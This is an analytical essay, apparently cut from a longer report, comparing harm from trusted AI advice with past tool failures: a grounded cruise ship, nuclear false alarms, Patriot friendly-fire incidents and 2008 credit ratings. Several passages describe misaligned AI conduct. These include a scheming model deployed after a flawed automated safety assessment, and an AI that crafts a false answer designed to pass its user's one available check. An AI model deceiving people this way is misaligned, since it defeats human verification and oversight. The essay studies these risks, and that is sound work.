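# How catastrophe through trusted AI advice differs from ordinary human error with tools

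## What is being compared, and what would count as a real difference

A decision aid is any instrument, model or program whose output people use to make a decision that stays formally theirs. Examples include a compass that gives a heading, an actuarial table that gives a life expectancy, and a computer model that forecasts tomorrow's rainfall. People have used decision aids for centuries. The aids are sometimes wrong, and some people who acted on the wrong output have done great harm.

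AI systems that answer questions, draft plans and carry out research are the newest decision aids. An advice-mediated catastrophe is a very large, hard-to-reverse harm caused by people acting on flawed AI advice or research. The AI itself takes no harmful action, whereas much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that do damage by their own actions. It is an open question whether such a catastrophe would be new or only a larger version of a ship's captain's mistake in trusting a bad chart.

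Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, reviews a line of proposals for "oracle" AIs, which would answer questions and have no other way to affect the world. Their appeal is that an AI that can only talk seems safe, because people remain free to ignore it. Oberman notes that these proposals drew doubts from the start, because a persuasive oracle can affect the world through the people who act on its answers.

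### A grounded ship and a misleading safety assessment

Ordinary tool error is harm from a decision aid that is faulty, misread or used outside its limits, where the fault serves nobody's aim. For example, on June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The officers on watch believed they were about 17 miles away from the shoal. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traces the error to the ship's GPS antenna cable, whose connection separated about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. The receiver's alarm sounded for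 one second, in a chart room behind the bridge console.

The officers had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. The second officer never saw a buoy he should have passed, but told the master he had. When lookouts reported a flashing red light, then blue and white water ahead, he did nothing. The ship also had a second receiver, which used the older Loran-C radio system and was accurate in that area. The grounding injured nobody and cost about $7 million.

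The only example we have of an advice-mediated catastrophe is a forecast about alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend and on finding out whether they do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes automating this research as a popular idea among safety-minded people in and around the leading AI companies. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set out how it could go wrong. In their scenario, AI agents run experiments on whether the next model is safe. People, with more and more help from the agents, combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment looks convincing but contains errors that nobody has noticed. The company deploys the model, which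 is misaligned, meaning that what it in effect pursues differs from what its developers intend. The research agents need not be scheming for this to happen, because it is enough that their work is flawed and people believe it.

### Too much trust, and too little

What happened on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even against other evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which the user never consults readily available evidence against the machine, from a strong form, in which the user knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The ship's chief officer, who assumed a buoy on the radar was the one he expected and did not confirm it by eye, fits the weak form. The second officer, who had heard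 the lookouts' reports, comes closer to the strong form.

Automation bias can lead users to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because no alert has come (an error of omission). Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. The cockpit instruments showed which engine was burning, but 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

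Jovchevski and colleagues count a user as biased only if evidence against the machine was available. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction while every other gauge agrees with it has made a mistake, but not because of automation bias. The same is true of someone who follows wrong AI advice that no available evidence contradicts, and telling that person to be more vigilant would not help much. The difficulty of checking also matters when contrary evidence is available. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report from earlier reviews that undue trust becomes more likely as verification gets harder. It can also become more likely as the machine gets more accurate, because people stop looking for faults in something that is usually right.

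People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a good tool. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, contrast the *Royal Majesty*, a case of overreliance, with paper mills whose operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Later researchers have studied a similar pattern called algorithm aversion, in which people who see an algorithm err may discount its advice from then on, even when it demonstrably outperforms them. Distrust therefore also harms people, and a rule that makes them slower to accept AI advice will sometimes make them slower to accept good advice.

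### Five proposed differences

Five features might separate AI advice from earlier decision aids. One is scale. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver misled the bridge of one ship, while a single AI model can advise a great many people at once, on almost any subject.

Another is correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to occur together across users, models or studies because they share a cause. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse as a group even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Hedden and Raghavan's later paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), concludes that some common objections to monoculture fail and that the others are not decisive against it in general.

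AI may also produce output that people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues point to tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Training that rewards whatever human reviewers approve of makes this worse. It leaves approval-selected errors, which are the mistakes that remain after training or review has removed the ones people notice.

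Deference norms are the shared rules or habits, written or not, about when people may act on output without further checking. The master of the *Royal Majesty* had one in his standing orders, which required officers to report a buoy they failed to see. Such norms may weaken as AI advice becomes routine. Oberman gives the example of a person who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them usually right and stops checking. A year later, the person follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. A norm erodes when a whole profession or office, rather than one person, stops checking in this way.

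The remaining proposal concerns motivated error, a wrong output that exists because it serves an aim of the tool's maker, of someone who paid, or of the model itself. An approval-selected error needs no such aim. *Friend or Foe* (2025) gives a small example of why an aim could matter. A health planner knows that 40% of a population needs treatment, but not which people. Some yes-or-no attribute also divides the population 40 to 60, and the planner asks an AI how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. An AI with other aims can give a false answer in which exactly 40% still need treatment, so the answer passes when the planner checks it against the one figure known for certain.

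### Degree or kind

To judge whether a proposed difference is real, we can ask whether a past decision aid had the same feature and whether the old remedies still work against it. The difference is one of kind if the remedies that worked against earlier tool failures no longer work, and one of degree if they only work less well. Precedents matter because they show which remedies people tried and how well those worked, but a feature with a long history can still resist every remedy. Novelty alone is a poor test, because almost anything about AI is new in some respect and an ordinary audit may be enough to deal with a new feature.

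Four remedies recur: a second source, an audit, a recall, and learning from the first failure. The NTSB's recommendations after the grounding covered most of them. The agency wanted bridge systems to compare positions from independent receivers and sound an alarm when they disagreed. It wanted a failure modes and effects analysis, a form of audit in which engineers work out what each possible failure of a system would lead to. It asked for formal training and for alarms that continue until someone silences them. It also sent recommendations to equipment makers and the rest of the industry, so that other ships could benefit from one ship's accident. A recall goes further by withdrawing or repairing every copy of a faulty product.

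Each remedy depends on a condition. A second source helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. An audit helps if the auditor can recognise the fault. A recall requires someone to trace the harm to the product in time to withdraw it. People can learn from the first failure only if they notice and survive it, so they need ground-truth feedback, which means finding out afterwards, from a source other than the adviser, whether the advice was right. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* got that feedback when the ship ran aground on a shoal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a safe way to get such feedback, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to put a misaligned AI into use before anyone finds the mistake.

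Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, observes that accidents happen without AI, so AI adds accidental harm only if it causes more than the systems it replaces. He says this could happen if AI errs more often than people in some domain but spreads anyway because it is cheaper, or if it errs less often but causes larger accidents. His examples are failures in infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, but the same condition applies to advice. Suppose human advisers are wrong in 2% of cases and an AI in 1%. For the same number of decisions, the AI adds harm only if its average mistake does more than twice as much damage as theirs. The comparison is harder when people use cheap AI advice for decisions they used to make without any advice, because the AI then replaces an unaided guess.

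### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Correlation between errors is one way that rarer mistakes can cause larger accidents. If n people each make one decision on AI advice, and each decision has a probability p of being wrong, the expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are correlated. With 1,000 decisions and a 1% error rate, that is 10 errors.

The correlation changes the spread around that average. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance term for every pair. Each decision contributes p(1−p), and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs contributes p(1−p)r, where r is the correlation between any two errors. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the result in a form equivalent to

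variance = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r].

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of this. Because r is multiplied by n−1, a correlation too small to notice between two users can have a large effect among a thousand. Medical statisticians use the same bracketed term, which they call the design effect, when they run trials on whole clinics or villages. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that with 1,000 people in a cluster, a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard error.

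| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Average harm, if harm grows with the square of the number of errors (r = 0 set to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 | 91 |

At r = 1, the thousand decisions amount to one decision, with a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of a thousand. If errors follow the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which the error rate varies from one batch of decisions to the next, then even at r = 0.1 roughly 65% of batches contain no errors and about one in forty contains more than a hundred. If errors were independent, only about one batch in 23,000 would contain none. High values of r are plausible when many people ask the same system the same question. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a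 correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model.

If harm simply adds up, correlation between errors doesn't change the average loss. When every error costs $1,000, the expected loss is $10,000 at any correlation. Bunching makes the average loss worse only where many errors at once do more harm than the same errors spread out, as in the table's last column. The standard example is banking. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) start from the observation that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail together. They show that banks which each diversify prudently, but in similar ways, can raise the chance of a joint failure. Bunching reduces the expected harm when a single error is enough to do all the damage. Across 1,000 decisions, that damage is nearly certain if errors are independent,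 but only a 1% risk if they are perfectly correlated.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) models farms that take fertilizer advice from AI models of differing accuracy. Each farm bears the loss from its own bad advice, and an additional loss grows with the square of the farms' combined error. With the additional loss set to zero, spreading farms evenly over several AI models increases the total loss, because some farms get less accurate advice with no offsetting benefit. With the additional loss set high, a limited spread lowers the modelled loss by 11% to 42% across five Moroccan cereal systems. Belgaid chose the size of the additional loss for illustration and did not measure it, so the percentages are weak evidence about real farms. The benefit also depends on the AI models making different mistakes, and no material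 benefit remained when Belgaid set the correlation between their shared errors to 0.95 or more.

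## Military warning systems: nuclear false alarms and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The United States built its Cold War missile warning system around two kinds of sensor that would make different mistakes. Infrared satellites looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Something on the ground that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor gives a radar nothing to track. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), calls this use of two sensor types "dual phenomenology" and describes it as a fundamental feature of the design.

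Checking one sensor against a second kind can make false alarms much rarer, but shared faults quickly reduce the benefit. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will give one on the same night about once in a million nights. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, this rises to about once in 10,000 nights, a hundred times as often.

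The sensors sent their data to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command in Colorado. NORAD analyzed the data and passed the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command center and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four command posts, so duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor data. They had little time to do so, because a missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

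Duty officers held a conference call when a signal was doubtful. If the threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders, and a further conference level would bring in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine calls, 147 calls about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever convened the conference that included the president.

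### Test data and a faulty chip

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. A declassified White House file, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), contains a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false.

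Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the sensor data contradicted NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the display. Brown says a threat assessment conference concluded that the alarm was false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

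The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, who heard it from the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In Gates's account, an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. and told him that 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

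Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data twice entered the system as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes the second case, in which an operator in Australia who had been given the wrong instructions set a switch that sent out simulated data as genuine. Under the new rule, everyone on the network had received 72 hours' notice of the test, so they recognized the error at once. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate center, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US government's auditors.

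A 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On June 3, 1980, the chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the half hour that followed from declassified records:

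| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
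| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes the first conference |
| 2:49 | The same officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

Hart and Goldwater report that every post concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers matched no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The procedures continued anyway. The senators say the threat assessment conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. According to the 2023 reconstruction, that explanation is far too generous, because NORAD had already reported several times that nothing was coming.

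Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. After these incidents, the officer received new instructions to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data first under most conditions. NORAD also changed the format of the test message and installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously could not see.

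The records leave some doubt about whether the chip was the cause. Contractors said it was, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. Official accounts also differ on how dangerous the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater deny that the country came close to nuclear war and say that the human part of the system worked. In testimony to Congress, GAO (1985) said that the false warnings of that period had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

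### Petrov's alarm

Just past midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a panel in a bunker south of Moscow flashed the word "Start". Within minutes, the satellites reported several more launches. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, took less than five minutes to judge the alarm false, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He told his story to The Washington Post in *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999).

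Petrov had less information than the Americans. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that his crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, and that the picture from the satellites' sensors did not confirm a launch. Because the picture and the alarm came from the same satellites, the picture could expose a software error but would have been much less useful for detecting a faulty sensor. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting, the kind of error the picture could reveal. Podvig (1994) notes that the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so it could not strictly follow the rule of confirming a warning with two kinds of detector.

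Petrov also reasoned that an American attack would not begin with a handful of missiles, that a surprise attack was unlikely, and that the satellite system was new and unreliable. He could not have launched anything himself. The system had automatically sent the alarm to the General Staff, and his assessment followed it through two intermediate command centers. Podvig thinks that if the leadership had believed the alarm, the most serious step it was likely to take was issuing a "preliminary command" that made a launch order possible. After that, Soviet procedure called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Podvig therefore thinks accounts of the incident somewhat exaggerate the danger.

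This account is reconstructed from interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories, because almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available, and Petrov himself is the source for his reasons. The same kinds of source describe a January 1978 alarm much like NORAD's. The commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack went to every higher command center, and an army command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles' projected impact.

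### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies objects on its radar partly by how they fly. One class is anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the Patriot battery. On the night of March 22, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as one of these missiles and fired, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

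The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* summarizes the British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defense. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

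The battery could also check a target with "identification friend or foe" equipment, which lets an aircraft answer a coded radio query. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's set had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. An aircraft with a broken set gives no answer, and neither does an enemy missile, so the silence seemed to confirm that the Tornado was a missile. The battery was also operating on its own, without its communications suite, and The Register (2004) quotes the official finding that its inexperienced troops relied heavily on technology.

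On April 2, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reached a view similar to the British inquiry's. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

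### What made the difference, and how much was luck

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had a working second source and several minutes to check it. The Patriot crew had one radar's classification, no transponder signal from the aircraft, and a minute to decide. SAC's controller acted within two minutes of the first false reading, scarcely slower than a Patriot crew, but he could reverse his order for pilots to start their engines, whereas a Patriot crew could not undo a missile strike on an aircraft.

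Whether operators expected the machine to be wrong also mattered. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces, and only one obeyed. Soviet operators knew their warning systems were unreliable and treated strange signals with suspicion. Peacetime also made doubt easier. A Patriot crew in a war zone had good reason to expect missiles, and hesitating over a real one could have gotten the crew killed, so comparing them with officers on a quiet night in Colorado is not entirely fair.

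A sceptic could argue that the nuclear false alarms ended harmlessly by luck, and that if one had ended in war, nobody would be drawing lessons from it. The number of harmless endings is weak evidence against this. If each of the five alarms (January 1978, November 1979, June 3 and 6, 1980, and September 1983) had carried a 45% chance of a nuclear launch, all five would still have ended harmlessly about one time in 20.

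The way the false alarms ended is better evidence than the number that ended safely. In 1979 and 1980, officers disbelieved the display because sensors installed to check such warnings showed no launches. They would have had the same grounds for doubt on most other nights, but not all. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that a false alert could have gone much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the sensors would have shown real launches. On March 15, 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine exercise had launched four missiles, one of which seemed at first to be heading for the United States. The American officers had a sound safeguard, but they were also lucky that the false alarms came when they did. Petrov had a weaker safeguard, and more of the credit goes to his judgment,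 his luck and the caution built into the procedures above him.

### Advice without a second sensor

The 2023 reconstruction of the June alarms includes a hypothetical in which SAC's screen showed a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of a missile count. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion either.

Some AI advice can be checked against a separate source, as Petrov's satellite warning could be checked against radar. A driver can compare directions with road signs, and a pharmacist can look up a dose. But when an AI system argues that a set of experiments shows a new model to be safe, no instrument measures whether the conclusion is true. People can ask another expert, or another AI model if its mistakes are different enough, but both will be judging the same experiments and perhaps the same argument, so their judgments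 are less independent than a radar reading.

In June 1980, the officers could also see that the numbers on their screens made no sense. That check works poorly against AI advice, which is usually coherent even when it is wrong. The test data of November 1979 are the closer parallel. They simulated an attack, so NORAD's staff could not dismiss them on sight and needed sensor data to show that they were false.

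Few decisions based on AI advice have to be made within six minutes, so an organization can usually require a delay. The delay is useful if people have other evidence to consult in the meantime. An organization can also appoint someone to challenge the advice, but that person needs reasons to doubt it. Soviet operators could draw on a history of malfunctions, whereas users of an AI adviser that is nearly always right have little practice doubting it.

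Starting with a reversible step, as SAC did, is the precaution that applies best to AI. A company can limit a new model's powers and give it to only a few users before releasing it widely. But SAC was certain to learn within half an hour whether an alarm was real, because real missiles would have landed by then. A company that releases a model in stages may see nothing wrong for months, even if its safety assessment was wrong.

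## Credit ratings and the 2008 financial crisis

Investors who bought American mortgage bonds in the mid-2000s also waited months, and sometimes years, to find out that the advice they relied on was wrong. That advice was a credit rating, an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time. The best grade is triple-A (AAA, or Aaa at Moody's). AA, A and BBB come next, and anything lower is "junk". Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business worldwide. A rating is a decision aid, because investors decide for themselves what to buy. The agencies produced ratings for mortgage bonds largely with computer models.

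### How risky loans became triple-A bonds

A bank can pool thousands of home loans and sell investors bonds that pay out of the borrowers' monthly payments. The bank divides these bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, into layers called tranches, which differ in who gets paid first. When borrowers default, the bottom layer absorbs the losses until it is wiped out, and then the next layer up starts to lose money. The top layer loses money only if defaults wipe out every layer beneath it, so it can earn a triple-A rating even if the loans are subprime, meaning that the borrowers have poor credit. Before the crisis, 80% to 95% of a typical subprime deal was rated triple-A.

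The layers just below the top were harder to sell. *The CDO Machine*, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes how banks solved this problem. They bought BBB and A layers from many mortgage securities, pooled them, and divided the pool into new layers, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). The agencies rated most of each CDO triple-A, although it consisted mainly of layers they had rated much lower. They accepted the banks' argument that pooling diversified the risk, so that if one security went bad, another had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. Some of the CDOs' lower layers then went into further CDOs.

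An agency's model needed assumptions about how often loans would default, how much a lender would recover by selling the house, and how closely defaults would move together. The agencies could estimate default rates and recoveries from past loans, but they had much less evidence on how defaults would move together in a national slump, because American house prices had not fallen steeply across the whole country since the 1930s.

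### The mistake with five loans

Suppose a pool holds five loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the top layer has a 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3.2 million, chance of losing money. If the loans always default together, the chance is 1 in 20. That is 160,000 times as high, even though each loan still has a 5% chance of default.

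Real loans are somewhere in between. Suppose a housing slump has a 5% chance and would raise each loan's chance of default to 50%. To keep each loan's overall chance of default at 5%, its chance when there is no slump must be about 2.6%. All five loans then default about 1 time in 640, almost always because of a slump.

A CDO makes the mistake worse. In a simple example, the middle layer of each pool loses money if two or more of its five loans default. A CDO combines the middle layers of five pools, and its top layer loses money only if all five middle layers do.

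| How the loans behave | Chance that the top layer of one pool loses money | Chance that the top layer of the CDO loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults are independent | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 170 million |
| A slump would hit every pool | 1 in 640 | 1 in 56 |
| All loans default together | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

The CDO's top layer looks about 50 times safer than the top layer of an ordinary pool if defaults are independent, but it is about 11 times riskier if a slump is possible. The agencies' models included some correlation, though too little, so their error was less crude than the one in this example.

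Getting the default rate wrong has a similar effect. If each loan's chance of default is 10% instead of 5%, the top layer of a single pool is 32 times as likely to lose money, even when defaults are independent. Finance professors Coval, Jurek and Stafford show that cutting a pool into layers magnifies errors in estimating the risk of its assets. They find that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation.

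The CDOs were also less diverse than they looked. About three quarters of those built from mortgage and similar securities consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006, near the top of the housing boom. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers in every region where subprime lending was common, so good loans in one region did not offset bad ones in another.

### How wrong the ratings were

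At a public hearing, the commission's chairman said that Moody's gave its triple-A rating to 42,625 residential mortgage securities from 2000 through 2007 (Angelides, 2010, *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*). It gave 9,029 of those ratings in 2006, more than 30 every working day, whereas only four American companies held a triple-A rating at the time of the hearing. Of the $869 billion of mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, he said, 83% were later downgraded.

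However, a downgrade is a change of opinion, and the investor may still be repaid in full. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) tracked payments on about 143,000 mortgage securities. By the end of 2013, those rated triple-A had lost only 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones among them had done particularly well. Ospina and Uhlig accept that even these losses were far larger than triple-A securities should suffer, but they call the misrating modest and dispute the usual view that it was a major cause of the crisis.

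They agree that the CDOs were much worse. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, counted 727 CDOs worth $641 billion and estimated that about $420 billion would eventually be lost. That figure covers every layer, including those that investors knew to be risky, but the triple-A layers did badly too. By the end of 2009, more than half by value of the triple-A layers issued from 2005 to 2007 had lost principal or been downgraded to junk. The worst errors were therefore in the securities that depended most on the assumption about correlation, as one would expect from the five-loan example.

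### A coding error at Moody's

Moody's also made a simpler mistake in a program for rating a different product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). A CPDO sold insurance against defaults by companies in a standard index, and it used leverage, which made its gains and losses large compared with the money investors had put in. Its notes promised two percentage points more than a benchmark interest rate for ten years. According to a report by the US securities regulator (SEC, 2010), Moody's had no model for such a product and built one. It gave the first CPDO a triple-A rating in September 2006 and had rated eleven more by the end of the year.

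In January 2007, an analyst in New York investigated why an investment bank's model was giving different results from Moody's, and found a coding error in the Moody's model. The error had raised the results for eleven of the twelve CPDOs by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. The affected notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

One member of the ratings committee, which met in France and Britain, wrote in an email that Moody's reputation was at risk, and proposed to minimize the effect on ratings rather than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but did not change the ratings. On April 27, the committee voted not to downgrade the notes. The notes were mostly performing well, so members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also worried about bad press, about investors who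 had relied on the ratings, and about proving right a competitor who had criticized them.

Moody's own written principles required committees to ignore such considerations. In June 2007, the company included those principles in its application to register with the SEC, and the executive who certified the application did not know what the committee had done. The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008 but blamed market conditions. In May, the *Financial Times* revealed the error. Moody's then investigated, admitted in July that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers. The SEC brought no fraud case because it was unsure whether US law applied to decisions made in Europe about notes sold there.

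When Moody's issued the ratings, the bug was an ordinary tool error, since nobody had put it there on purpose. After the committee's vote, the ratings stayed wrong because that suited Moody's, which made them motivated errors. Checking against a second source, a separately built model, exposed the bug about four months after the first rating. But the people who learned of the bug had a reason to keep quiet, and it became public only when a newspaper reported it.

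Other errors went uncorrected for longer. Fortune (2015) reports that Moody's had just admitted an old miscalculation in its ratings of subprime bonds. Most of the affected bonds were originally rated triple-A, but nearly half had already fallen to CCC+ or lower, well below investment grade, so correcting the mistake made little difference. According to the SEC (2018), Moody's agreed that year to pay $15 million over failures in its internal controls on the models it used to rate US mortgage securities.

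### Why buyers did not catch the mistake

Comparing models could catch a coding error, but not an assumption that the banks and the agencies shared. At least two agencies rated most CDOs, and the commission found that their views tended to agree. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, told the commission that he had relied on the agencies and that the stability and consistency of their ratings had lulled him. He had taken the agencies' agreement as a sign of accuracy, but they could also agree because they had made the same mistake.

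The mistake also spread around the world. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how foreign investors bought triple-A mortgage securities because they wanted something almost as safe as US government debt that paid slightly more. Banks, insurers, university endowments and pension funds all used the same ratings. So scale and correlated errors, two of the features that might set AI advice apart, were already present in 2006.

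Buyers could have examined the loans themselves instead of relying on the rating, but few had the time. If each prospectus runs to 200 pages, a buyer would have to read 20,000 pages to understand a CDO that holds layers of 100 mortgage securities, and a CDO made of 100 such CDOs could require two million. No central repository collected the monthly reports on the loans. Ospina and Uhlig needed several months to assemble their data, largely because their data provider limited downloads.

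Checking was possible but expensive. Some insurance companies and mutual funds understood that triple-A securities could carry different risks, according to research by Chernenko and colleagues cited by Ospina and Uhlig. Some large firms inspected samples of the loans they were buying and repackaging. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, they knew that many of the loans fell short of the lenders' own standards and sold them to investors without disclosing this. The chief executive of Citigroup said that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

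The bridge crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted the GPS out of habit, whereas deference to credit ratings was partly a matter of law. A 2001 US rule let banks hold $1.60 of capital against $100 of triple-A mortgage securities, compared with $4 against $100 of ordinary home loans. A banker who distrusted the ratings could refuse to buy the securities, but a competitor who accepted the ratings could do more business with the same capital. Many pension funds and money market funds could buy only highly rated debt, whatever their managers thought of the agencies. This kind of deference norm does not change as people gain experience with the tool, because it stays in force until somebody changes the rule.

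### Did the agencies' customers cause the errors?

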